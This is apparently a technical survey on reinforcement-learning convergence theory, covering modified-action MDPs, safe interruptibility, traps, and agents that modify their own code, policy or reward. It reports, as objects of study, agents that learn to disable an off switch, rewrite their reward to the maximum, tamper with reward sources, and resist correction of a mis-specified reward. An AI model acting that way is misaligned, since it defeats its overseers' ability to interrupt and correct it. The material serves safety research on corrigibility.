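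*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test environment for this problem. An agent crosses a grid to reach a gold coin, which gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A flask of whisky lies on the way. Drinking it gives a reward of 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so the agent then moves at random most of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold. The agent can observe whether it has drunk the whisky.

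Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, for a million steps each. The version with the Q-learning update drank the whisky, while the version with the Sarsa update learned to walk around it and earned more reward. They attributed the difference to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy. Q-learning estimates the value of the best policy as if the agent could follow it, and after the whisky the best policy is still to go straight to the gold. Sarsa estimates the value of what the agent actually does, including the random moves it makes after drinking.

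### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, turned this kind of problem into a general model, the modified-action Markov decision process. It consists of an ordinary MDP and a modification rule

P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. In an ordinary MDP this is simply π(a | s). After the whisky, it is 0.1 × π(a | s) plus 0.9 times the probability of a under some fixed random behaviour. The state records whether the agent has drunk, so the rule itself never changes.

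The modification may depend on the whole policy, not just on its action in the current state. The model therefore also covers a supervisor who inspects a policy before allowing it to run, and an engineer who compresses a policy to fit on cheaper hardware. In every case, the learner observes which action it executed and updates the entry for that action.

Langlois and Everitt consider table-based learners with the target r + γ Q(s′, a′). The algorithms differ in the next action a′:

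- Q-learning uses the action with the highest entry in s′.
- Virtual Sarsa draws a′ from the agent's policy, even if the agent then executes something else.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that the agent executes next.

In an ordinary MDP, the two forms of Sarsa are equivalent. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Sarsa converges to Q\* in this setting if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and its policy becomes greedy in the limit.

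### The general theorem

Let Λ be a rule that gives the probability of each next action a′, given the state s′ and the current table. Langlois and Everitt's theorem has these premises:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and the rewards are bounded.
- The step sizes for each state-action pair meet the classical condition.
- The rule the learner uses at step t approaches Λ uniformly, meaning at the same pace for all tables.
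- A consistent table exists, that is, a table Q^Λ with

Q^Λ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ Λ(a′ | s′, Q^Λ) Q^Λ(s′, a′).

The theorem states that Q^Λ is then the only consistent table and that the learner's table converges to it with probability 1.

Q-learning's consistency equation is the Bellman equation of the unmodified MDP, so the table converges to that MDP's Q\* if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. The modification affects how often the agent updates each entry but not the entry's limit. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same Q\* if it meets this condition and its policy becomes greedy. Empirical Sarsa's equation includes the modification rule, and the algorithm converges if there is a greedy policy and a table that are consistent with each other.

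A simplified version of the gridworld shows the difference. The agent is two steps from the gold, with the whisky in between, and a detour around the whisky takes four steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, the gold gives 50, the whisky gives 5, and γ is 0.99. After drinking, the agent executes "wait" with probability 0.9, regardless of the action its policy chose. The table gives the values the algorithms converge to once exploration has faded.

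| | Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| after the whisky: step forward | 49 | 49 |
| after the whisky: wait | 47.5 | 35.3 |
| value carried back from that state | 49 | 36.7 |
| at the start: drink | 52.5 | 40.3 |
| at the start: take the detour | 44.6 | 44.6 |

All three algorithms assign a value of 49 to a step forward if the agent executes it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa propagate this 49 back to the start, so drinking gets a higher value than the detour. Empirical Sarsa propagates the average over executed actions, 0.1 × 49 + 0.9 × 35.3 = 36.7, and takes the detour. The real return from drinking is 40.3, so the Q-learner overestimates it by about 12. More experience does not correct this error, because the table has already converged to the correct values for an undamaged agent.

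*Discovering Agents* (2022), which re-analyses the model in causal terms, notes that ignoring how actions get overridden is generally suboptimal. But a designer may want an agent to ignore this. In an example from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. A robot that counted these interruptions as part of its task would have a reason to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong had already proved that Q-learning disregards such interruptions in the limit, and Langlois and Everitt extended the result to modifications that depend on the policy.

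### An example with no consistent solution

Langlois and Everitt give an example in which Empirical Sarsa's existence condition fails. It has one state, three actions and γ = 0.9. Action 1 has a value of 2 and action 2 has a value of −2, whatever the policy. Action 3 gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the same state. The agent's action is modified only if the policy picks action 3 with probability 1, and the agent then executes action 2 instead.

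Suppose the policy picks action 3 with probability p and otherwise action 1. As long as p is below 1, nothing modifies the action, and the value of action 3 satisfies Q₃ = 1 + 0.9 [ (1 − p) × 2 + p Q₃ ]. This gives

Q₃ = (2.8 − 1.8p)/(1 − 0.9p),

which is 2.8 at p = 0, about 3.5 at p = ½, and close to 10 when p is close to 1. Action 3 is always better than action 1, so a greedy policy must pick it with certainty. But at p = 1 the agent's next executed action is action 2, so Q₃ drops to 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The greedy policy is now to pick action 1, which brings p back to 0 and Q₃ back to 2.8. No policy is greedy for the values that it produces. (The printed proof has a different formula for Q₃ and names action 2 as the greedy choice at p = 1, but these slips don't affect the conclusion.)

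The problem would not appear during training, because a policy that is still exploring never picks any action with certainty, so the modification never occurs. Empirical Sarsa with fading exploration would therefore behave as in the unmodified MDP, and its table entry for action 3 would converge to 10. If someone then switched exploration off, the agent would pick action 3 with certainty, execute action 2 and get −2. The existence condition is thus sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and a converged table can give badly wrong values for the policy that its designer deploys.

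The example depends on a sudden jump at p = 1. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, proved that if the environment responds continuously to the agent's policy, a performatively stable policy, which the paper calls ratifiable, always exists. The same kind of fixed-point argument applies to modified actions. Suppose the probability of the modification rises linearly from 0 at p = 0.9 to 1 at p = 1. A policy that picks action 3 with probability 0.922 and action 1 otherwise is then consistent, because the modification occurs 22 per cent of the time, which lowers the value of action 3 to 2, the same as action 1.

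Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may not converge to it. An agent that takes its highest-rated action with probability near 1 cannot follow a mixed policy that takes one action with probability 0.922 and another with probability 0.078. Bell and colleagues proved that in some environments where the only ratifiable policy is mixed, such agents cannot converge to any policy.

### Two consistent solutions

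The proof of the general theorem has a gap when the modification depends on the policy. It compares the learner's table with the consistent one as if both led to the same distribution of next actions. These distributions can differ, because different tables can produce different policies and therefore different modifications.

The uniqueness claim can fail if the trigger in the last example changes. Suppose the modification applies when the policy picks action 1 with probability above 0.9, and then makes the agent execute action 2 nine times out of ten. If the policy always picks action 3, the modification never applies, action 3 is worth 10, and picking it is greedy. If the policy always picks action 1, the next executed action is worth 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6 on average. Action 3 is then worth 1 − 0.9 × 1.6 = −0.44 and action 1 is worth 2, so picking action 1 is also greedy. Both tables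 are consistent, and Empirical Sarsa can settle on either, depending on its initial table.

The gap does not affect the results for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, because the maximum in their consistency equation never increases the largest difference between two tables. It does not affect the whisky example either. After drinking, Empirical Sarsa's expected next value is 0.1 times the highest entry plus 0.9 times a fixed average of the entries, and neither part increases that difference. Multiplying by γ makes the update a contraction, so exactly one consistent table exists. Orseau and Armstrong used a similar argument for interruptions that depend only on the state.

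### Exploration that the modification blocks

In an ordinary MDP, an agent that picks a random action with a small fixed probability ε eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. When actions can be modified, this may not satisfy the theorem's condition, which concerns executed actions. If the whisky in the simplified example made the agent wait every time instead of with probability 0.9, the agent would never execute "forward" after drinking, however often its policy chose it. The entry for that action would keep its starting value, and Q-learning would not converge to Q\*.

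Orseau and Armstrong therefore put a cap on the probability that an interruption takes effect, and let the cap rise toward 1. One of their schedules sets

ε = c/√n and cap = 1 − c′/√n

at the nth visit to a state, with c and c′ between 0 and 1. An agent with m actions then executes each of them with probability at least cc′/(mn). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the agent executes every action infinitely often, provided that it can get from any state to any other. With two actions and c = c′ = 1, the lower bound guarantees only about seven expected tries of an action in the first million visits. If ε and the remaining chance of avoiding an interruption both shrank like 1/n, the sum would be finite and the guarantee would disappear.

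### The experiment

Langlois and Everitt tested the predictions in a smaller version of the whisky-and-gold environment, 4 cells wide and 2 high instead of 6 by 3. Random moves do less harm on a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt biased these moves away from the goal. After the agent drank the whisky, each of its actions had a 0.9 probability of being replaced by a random one, which was left or down with probability 0.4 each and right or up with probability 0.1 each. The discount factor was 0.99.

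They compared Q-learning, the two forms of Sarsa, and UH-CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that tries out whole policies and keeps adjusting them toward those with higher total reward. The three table-based learners used a step size of one over the number of visits and explored with a constant ε of 0.1. The convergence results for Sarsa require ε to fade, but Langlois and Everitt state that this makes no difference to the resulting policies here. Langlois and Everitt report 15 independent runs per algorithm and 10⁸ training steps, and classify each trained policy by whether it is more likely to move toward the whisky or away from it at its first real choice. (Their appendix gives 10 runs of 10⁷ steps, and adds that all runs of an algorithm ended with the same behaviour.)

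The same four algorithms also learned an off-switch task from Leike and colleagues' collection. In this task, an interruption may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first takes a longer path to a button that disables the switch.

| Algorithm | Drinks the whisky | Disables the off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | yes | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | yes | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | no | yes |
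| UH-CMA-ES | no | yes |

These results contradict the on-policy versus off-policy explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, since its target uses an action drawn from its current policy, yet it drinks the whisky just as Q-learning does. The behavior depends instead on whether the effects of executed actions enter the target. This account fits a result from Leike and colleagues, whose Rainbow agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky when its Q-learning targets included the rewards of three successive steps instead of one.

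No algorithm in the table behaves as a designer would want in both tasks, because each either accounts for modifications or does not. A designer can avoid this problem by choosing what the learner records. If it records the action its policy chose after the whisky, the stumbling becomes part of the environment's transitions. In the simplified example, Q-learning would then value the state after the whisky at 36.7 and take the detour. This requires the modification to depend only on the state and the chosen action.

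Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications of later actions but not of the current one, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value as if that action were certain to be executed. Langlois and Everitt showed this with a three-armed bandit that gives rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the modification favours arms that the policy gives low probability. In 100 runs per algorithm, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always chose the first arm but mostly executed the other two, for an average reward of −0.46. UH-CMA-ES learned to put most of its probability on the worst arm and averaged 0.55.

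### What stays fixed

In all of these results, actions alter the agent only by changing what its policy leads it to do. Drinking the whisky changes which table entries the agent updates and how often, but the proofs require the update rule, the discount factor and the rewards to stay the same. If the whisky also halved the step size at every later visit, the step sizes would have a finite sum, and the table could stop far from any consistent solution. If it lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.5, the table would move toward the values of a different problem. The model therefore excludes agents that can choose their next policy or rewrite their update rule.

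## Why the theorems do not cover self-modifying agents

In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent's actions affect only its environment. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) describes this as unrealistic for an agent that is part of the environment it acts on. In that paper's model, each action also selects the agent's next policy, and an ordinary agent is the special case with only one policy to select. When the agent can select from more than one policy, every premise of the classical theorem can fail.

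### What self-modification does to each premise

The classical proof assumes a fixed update rule, because every late update has to move the table toward Q\*. Suppose the pump agent edits one word of its rule so that the target uses the lowest entry for the next state instead of the highest. The edited rule is still a contraction and the table still converges, but to different values: 1 for running and 0 for washing when the pump is clean, and 0.2 for running and 0 for washing when it is clogged. The greedy policy then runs the clogged pump forever and earns 0.2 per step instead of about 0.67.

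If an agent edits itself finitely many times and the last edit leaves it with ordinary Q-learning, the theorem applies from that point on, because Q-learning converges from any starting table. The difficulty is with agents that keep editing. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes such an agent as a learner whose state includes its update rule and the layer that decides which edits to accept. Two-timescale and meta-gradient methods also change how a learner updates, but they do so under a fixed outer rule, whereas this agent can edit its outer rule too.

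The proof also tracks the largest error in a table with a fixed, finite number of entries. Suppose the agent keeps adding entries, for example by splitting the clean state according to the hour, the weather and so on. Each new entry for running a clean pump starts at zero, which is wrong by 1.6, so adding one brings the largest error back to at least 1.6. The largest error may therefore never converge to zero, even if each entry does converge.

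An agent that keeps halving its step sizes breaks the step-size condition, because they no longer add up to infinity. The proof also requires the agent to fix each step size before it sees the observation. Suppose an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent has edited its rule to skip any update that would lower its estimate of the arm's value. The remaining step sizes still add up to infinity, but the estimate converges to 1 instead of ½ because the noise in the updates it keeps no longer has mean zero.

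A common contraction is harder still to preserve. An agent that chooses its own rules could alternate between two that each converge on their own, like the two matrices that made the error grow without limit. Even rules that share a norm and a fixed point can fail to converge if their contraction weakens over time. The factors 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on are all below 1, but their product never falls below ½, so at least half the initial error remains. For edits to a program, there may be no norm at all. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives a formal model of agents that generate their own modifications, but it defines no metric on the set of modifications. Contraction requires a measure of distance, so a proof about those modifications needs a different argument.

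The reward may change as well. If the pump agent edits its reward to be 1 at every step, all four table entries converge to 2. The table is exactly right for the edited reward, and every policy is greedy with respect to it, but it is useless for choosing actions under the original reward.

The theorems also assume that the agent tries every action infinitely often. A self-modifying agent can break this assumption by deleting an action or by setting its exploration rate to zero. Even satisfying the assumption can lose the guarantee, because an agent that tries every action also tries the ones that change how it learns.

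### A learner that switches itself off

Suppose an agent has three arms that give rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at every pull. After the agent pulls arm 3 and records the reward, it never updates its table again. The discount factor is 0, so each entry estimates the reward of one arm. All entries start at zero, and the step size is 1/(n + 1) at the nth pull of an arm. With probability 0.9 the agent pulls the arm with the highest entry, choosing the lowest-numbered one in a tie, and with probability 0.1 it pulls an arm at random.

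Without the side effect, this agent meets every premise of the classical theorem. It pulls each arm with probability at least 1/30 at every step, so it pulls each one infinitely often, and its entries converge to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. It then earns 0.69 per step, the most it can earn given its random pulls.

With the side effect, the same exploration stops the agent from learning. While arm 3's entry is zero, the agent pulls that arm only at random, with probability 1/30 per step, so the first pull comes after 30 steps on average. The chance that the agent is still learning is about 36 per cent after 30 steps, 3 per cent after 100 and 1 in 26,000 after 300.

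In a typical run, the agent pulls arm 1 at the first step and keeps preferring it. It tries arm 2 once along the way, say at step 12, and arm 3 at step 30. The table then stays as follows:

| Arm | Reward | Pulls so far | Sum of step sizes | Final entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 28 | 2.96 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

From then on, the agent pulls the worst arm on 93 per cent of steps and earns 0.51 per step. It still pulls every arm infinitely often, so the exploration premise holds, but the step sizes now have a finite sum. The table ranks arm 3 highest only if the agent pulls it within the first few steps, which happens in about one run in ten.

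No exploration schedule makes the theorem apply, because the entry for arm 3 can receive at most one update. Exploring less causes a different failure. If the agent explores with probability 1/(t + 1)² at step t, it has an 80 per cent chance of never pulling arm 3, the best arm, whose entry then stays at zero.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Most of the theory of irreversible actions concerns traps in the environment. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) repeats an example by Marcus Hutter with two environments and a single choice. In the first, one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in cannot do well in both. If it picks either action with certainty, its regret after m steps is m in one of the environments, and if it tosses a coin, its expected regret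 is m/2 in each. The same calculation applies if the two actions are edits to the agent's own code, one of which ruins it.

Regret guarantees therefore assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) calls an environment recoverable if the value lost through past mistakes, however bad, shrinks to zero over time once the agent switches to the best policy. In a recoverable environment, if the discounting meets some conditions, an agent whose expected value approaches the optimum has regret that grows more slowly than time.

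Leike and colleagues note that this assumption is very strong with the usual discounting by γ^t. Even the pump violates it. The expected value of its state is about 1.33 after a long run of the best policy but 0.8 after a long run of neglect, because the pump is then clogged, and this gap never closes. They suggest a form of discounting under which the agent looks further ahead as time passes, so that the loss from one wash becomes negligible.

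*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) measures performance by long-run average reward instead of discounted reward. Ryabko and Hutter call an environment value-stable if, after any k actions, the agent can return to the optimal level of reward, and the reward lost in doing so grows more slowly than k. For any countable collection of such environments, they construct a policy that reaches the best average reward in every one. An environment where it always takes k steps to undo k mistakes is not value-stable, but it meets a weaker condition, that the best average remains attainable after any finite history. For environments that meet this weaker condition, they guarantee only that the agent's average keeps returning close to the best one.

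The three-armed environment passes all of these tests. It has a single state, and arm 3 still yields 0.7 after learning has stopped, so switching to the best policy would recover the full reward. But the agent can no longer make that switch. The tests measure only what the best policy could still achieve. For a self-modifying agent, they would also have to check whether the agent can still find that policy.

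One response to traps is to use a weaker standard of optimality. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its value approaches the best value still achievable from its current position, with probability 1. Losses from earlier mistakes do not count. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent in a trap therefore counts as optimal, since all its actions are equally bad. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed an agent that meets this standard by exploring at random, with a probability that approaches zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

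Even this modest goal leads agents into traps. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) assumes that the environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever. It proves that, in any situation that keeps recurring, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent follows every computable course of action, for any number of steps, infinitely often. If the agent tried one only n times, it would be far from optimal in a computable environment that looks the same so far but gives perfect rewards forever after the next attempt.

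Therefore, with probability 1, any given event either happens or eventually becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the capacity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation.

The argument extends to self-modification. Suppose one action erases the agent's learning code, and the agent keeps getting opportunities to take it. Until the agent first takes that action, its experience is the same as it would be if the action were harmless. If the action were harmless, the agent would take it infinitely often. So the agent takes the action that erases its code at least once, with probability 1.

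This conclusion applies only to agents that aim to succeed in every computable environment, and *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that no computable agent can do so. Agents that stop exploring can avoid the trap. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that gets a reward of ½ per step from a safe action. A second action gives 0 but may switch to giving 1 at some unknown time. The agent initially assigns a probability of ½ to this never happening. At γ = 0.9, with values scaled so that a reward of 1 per step forever is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another attempt would have an expected value below 0.46, so the agent should stop trying, and it will never find out if the action starts giving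 rewards later.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Its long-run performance is at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. The protection depends on the mentor knowing not to pull arm 3 too early.

### Counting the learner as part of the state

Defenders of the theorems can reasonably reply that the agent's table, exploration rate and code are all stored in memory, which is as much a part of the world as the pump is. If the state of the process includes them, the next state depends only on the current one, with probabilities that never change. The processor follows a single fixed algorithm, which is to execute whatever code is in memory. On this description, an edit by the agent moves the process to another state but doesn't change the process itself.

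*Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of this idea, in which an environment seems to change only because the agent cannot observe its full state. The paper treats this hidden-state view as complementary to the one in which the rules themselves change, and notes that the hidden-state view makes convergence analysis easier to formalise. This view also emphasises other complications, such as non-Markovian observations and states from which the agent cannot return.

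The enlarged state helps analyse the three-armed example because it includes a switch that is on while the agent learns and off afterwards. The process enters the "off" states with probability 1/30 per step and never leaves them, which is where the figure of 30 steps comes from. A designer who knows about the switch can see that the agent should learn about the other arms first, or always pull arm 3.

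The reply leads to a convergence theorem. If the memory and the environment are finite, the whole process is a Markov chain with finitely many states, so its average reward converges with probability 1, whatever edits the agent makes. But the theorem does not give the limit, which is 0.51 in most runs of the three-armed example.

The Q-learning theorem's guarantee of a good limit does not carry over, because the enlarged states practically never recur. The classical step size depends on visit counts, so the enlarged state includes them. Since these counts only grow, even an ordinary Q-learner is never in the same enlarged state twice. Leaving out the counts hardly helps. If the pump's four entries are 32-bit numbers, there are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, and visiting each of them once would take about 10²² years at a billion steps per second. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about environments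 that keep entering new states, where they consider methods designed for MDPs helpless. A conversation, for example, never returns to the same state. Function approximation can generalize from one state to another, but it brings back the divergence problems that tables avoid.

The enlarged process also leaves no separate learner that could converge. In the classical theorem, the table is outside the MDP. Once the table is part of the state, the current state determines the probability of every action, so a learner has nothing to choose. Adding a second learner, with a table of values for the enlarged states, would restore the choice. If the agent cannot edit that learner, this is the familiar case of a fixed outer rule. If it can, the second learner must also be part of the state, which again leaves no separate learner. The machine also could not store such a table in its own memory, because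 b bits of memory have 2^b configurations and the table would need at least one entry for each. The processor stays fixed, but that does not ensure learning, because it can also execute programs that never learn.

Regret bounds run into a further problem, since they compare the agent with something better. In the three-armed example, several comparisons seem reasonable:

| Standard of comparison | Reward per step | Loss of the agent that stopped learning |
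|---|---|---|
| always pulling arm 3 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| the same learner without the side effect | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| whatever the agent's current code can still do | 0.51 | 0 |

Every agent is perfect by the last standard, while the first may require behaviour that no version of the agent could have found. If the agent can edit its reward, it can also change the unit in which regret is measured. An agent that sets every reward to 1 has no regret under the new reward, however badly it does under the old one.

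We cannot tell from the enlarged process which comparison is right, because it contains only the actual agent. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that asking how a different agent would have done already assumes a division of the world into an agent and an environment where another agent could take its place. In their view, making that division is most of the difficulty.

### Agents without a boundary

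Demski and Garrabrant call the standard theories of rational action dualistic because they place the agent outside its environment, like someone playing a video game who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on, and its future self is another part of its environment. It has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around it.

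On this view, the premises of a fixed update rule, a fixed table and a fixed reward all fail because they assume a boundary that the agent's actions cannot cross. Without that boundary, it is unclear even what the theorems are about. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) notes that it may be impossible to define self-modification if nothing separates the agent from its environment. The paper therefore assumes a dualistic agent with special actions for modifying itself.

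Demski and Garrabrant also describe a problem with exploration that more data would not solve. Suppose an agent that occasionally acts at random applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. An unpredictable, one-off theft might go unpunished, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy would not get the job. The agent learns from exploration only what happens when it steals unpredictably. A self-modifying agent has a similar problem if it tries an edit briefly and then reverses it, because others may respond differently to an edit they expect to last.

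*Embedded Agency* is an informal survey of open problems and doesn't prove that embedded learners fail. For many programs, engineers can also add the separation between agent and environment that the classical theorem requires. The pump agent has this separation if the files containing its update rule and reward are read-only and it cannot get around that protection.

### Self-modification as ordinary learning

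One can also see self-modification as nothing new. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) point out in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that a program that switches from gradient descent to Newton's method once some condition holds is still an ordinary online learning algorithm, because it defines a single map from histories to updates. Cohen and colleagues similarly remark that one fixed policy can behave one way for the first 100 steps and another way afterwards.

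A self-modifying agent still follows some map from histories to actions, so results about what no policy can achieve apply to it. Hutter's example with the two opposite traps holds for every such map, and so do the lower bounds on dynamic regret in drifting environments. Self-modification cannot avoid these limits as long as the environment responds only to the agent's actions and not to its code. The positive theorems, however, each describe a particular map, such as Q-learning with suitable step sizes. If an agent edits itself so that it no longer runs Q-learning, it follows a different map, and the theorem for Q-learning does not apply to it.

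Treating the agent as an online learner also reveals a risk that it will overfit its choice of update rules. Wang and colleagues warn that this can happen when the agent picks rules by their results on limited data, even if each rule is sound. Suppose an agent tests 1,000 rules in 100 trials each, and every rule succeeds half the time. The best rule will appear to succeed about 66 per cent of the time, but the agent would gain nothing by adopting it. Wang and colleagues' proofs concern supervised learning from independent examples, so they do not supply the missing theorems for reinforcement learning.

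### When a failed premise does no harm

When a premise fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but the agent may still do well. Suppose the three-armed agent uses a step size of 1/n instead of 1/(n + 1), and nothing else changes. The first pull of an arm now sets its entry to the reward received. For arm 3 that is 0.7, higher than either of the other entries can be. Learning still stops after 30 steps on average, and the entry for arm 2 may still be zero. But the agent now favours arm 3 forever and earns 0.69 per step, as much as if it had kept learning.

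This works only because the rewards contain no noise. If arms 1, 2 and 3 instead returned 1 with probabilities 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and 0 otherwise, the first pull of arm 3 would have a 30 per cent chance of returning 0, in which case its entry would stay at zero.

Other edits leave the premises intact. An agent that recompiles its update rule into faster code changes its program but computes the same numbers, so the theorem for Q-learning still applies.

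Proofs of failure exist for particular agents, such as the three-armed agent with a step size of 1/(n + 1), and for particular sets of environments, such as the pair with opposite traps, where no agent can do well in both. It is impossible to prove that every agent able to modify itself fails to converge, because an agent that never uses this ability behaves exactly like an ordinary Q-learner.

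## What has been proved about agents that modify themselves

Several theorems apply to agents that use their ability to change themselves. Most guarantee that a change does no harm, which is weaker than guaranteeing convergence to a good policy. Each depends on something that constrains the changes, such as perfect planning, a proof of benefit or a test on fresh data.

### Agents that foresee their own edits

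In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues asked when an agent would choose to modify itself in a way that harms it. In their model, each action also specifies the agent's next policy, and an agent that specifies its current policy stays as it is. A policy here maps the entire history to an action, so an ordinary Q-learner follows a single policy throughout, even though its Q-table changes.

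The results depend on how the agent evaluates changes to itself. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates future outcomes with the reward function it will have at that time. An "ignorant" agent uses its current reward function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A "realistic" agent also uses its current reward function but correctly predicts which policy will choose its actions.

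The table shows the value each agent assigns to running the pump while also making an edit, when the pump is clean and γ is ½.

| Agent | No edit | Adopt "always run" | Set every reward to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| hedonistic | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| ignorant | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| realistic | 1.6 | 1.47 | between 1 and 1.6 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its rewards because this gives it a value of 2, the highest possible. The ignorant agent is indifferent between all edits, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its policy because always running the pump would lower its value by 0.13.

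Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the original reward function. They assume that edits have no direct effect on the environment or on how the agent scores events in it. The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, but the agent follows it in selecting a successor that would act suboptimally after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a lower expected value than the original policy. Selecting it would therefore be suboptimal, which contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal.

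Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already argued that agents would not choose to change their utility functions. According to Everitt and colleagues, that proof shows only that some optimal policy avoids self-modification, which is also true for the ignorant agent. Their theorem applies to every optimal policy of a realistic agent, regardless of how the agent breaks ties.

The theorem shows that self-modification preserves optimality if the agent's first policy is already optimal for its beliefs and the agent knows what each edit would do. It doesn't show that self-modification makes a suboptimal policy optimal. It also doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the source of its rewards, for example by altering a chess program so that it reports wins.

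A realistic agent may also modify itself in ways its designer would regret. Exploration usually lowers expected reward, so Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may modify itself to stop exploring, which would violate an assumption of the Q-learning theorem. If the designer specified the wrong reward function, the agent would also resist having it corrected.

### Small planning errors can grow

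No real agent plans perfectly. Tětek and colleagues studied agents whose choices give an expected discounted reward at most ε below the best possible. They found that self-modification can make the loss grow exponentially.

Suppose the agent is within ε of optimal at step 1. Let δ be the expected reward it loses from step t onwards because of the policy in force by then, discounted back to step t. Seen from step 1, the same loss counts only γ^(t−1)δ, and this cannot exceed ε. Therefore

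δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1).

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so δ also cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound doubles about every 69 steps:

| Step | Largest expected loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.027 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 918 and later | 100 |

The last figure is the maximum, equal to losing a reward of 1 at every step forever. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact with an agent that adopts a new policy at every step. With these numbers, its first 917 policies earn 1 per step and all later ones earn 0. The agent's loss at step 918 is the maximum, but valued from step 1 that loss is only 0.0099.

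Better planning delays the collapse only slightly. If ε is reduced from 0.01 to 0.0001, the bound takes 458 more steps to reach 100. With heavier discounting, the maximum loss comes sooner. When γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the bound reaches its maximum of 10 at step 67.

A fixed policy that worked for 917 steps and then stopped would also be within 0.01 of optimal at step 1. The growth therefore comes from requiring near-optimality only at the start. Tětek and colleagues compare the self-modifying agent with one that stays within ε of optimal in every situation. An agent that cannot edit its planning procedure may stay that accurate for life, but a self-modifying agent can become less accurate because adopting a bad procedure for the distant future is only a small error today.

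If the designer really cares about discounted reward, the total loss is only 0.01. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they would still mind if the agent stopped working after 917 steps.

The bound is also an average over what the agent might observe. Suppose the agent plans to act as badly as possible from step 2 onwards if it makes a certain observation, which has probability 0.0001. At step 1, the expected loss from this plan is 0.0001 × 99 = 0.0099, so the bound allows it. If the agent does make that observation, its loss is already the full 100 at step 2.

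Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. Suppose the agent plans perfectly, but its reward function is wrong by up to ε at each step. All its later policies are then optimal for that same reward function, by the theorem of Everitt and colleagues, so the error stays within ε. The agent's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), so choosing the policy with the highest estimate loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With the numbers above, this bound is 2 at both step 1 and step 10,000.

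Tětek and colleagues also found constant bounds for agents with wrong predictions or too low a discount factor. A constant bound can still be large. If the agent's predicted probabilities for the next observation can be off by 0.01, the bound at γ = 0.99 is

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − 0.01)) = 99.5,

almost the maximum loss.

### Keeping the changes that speed up reward

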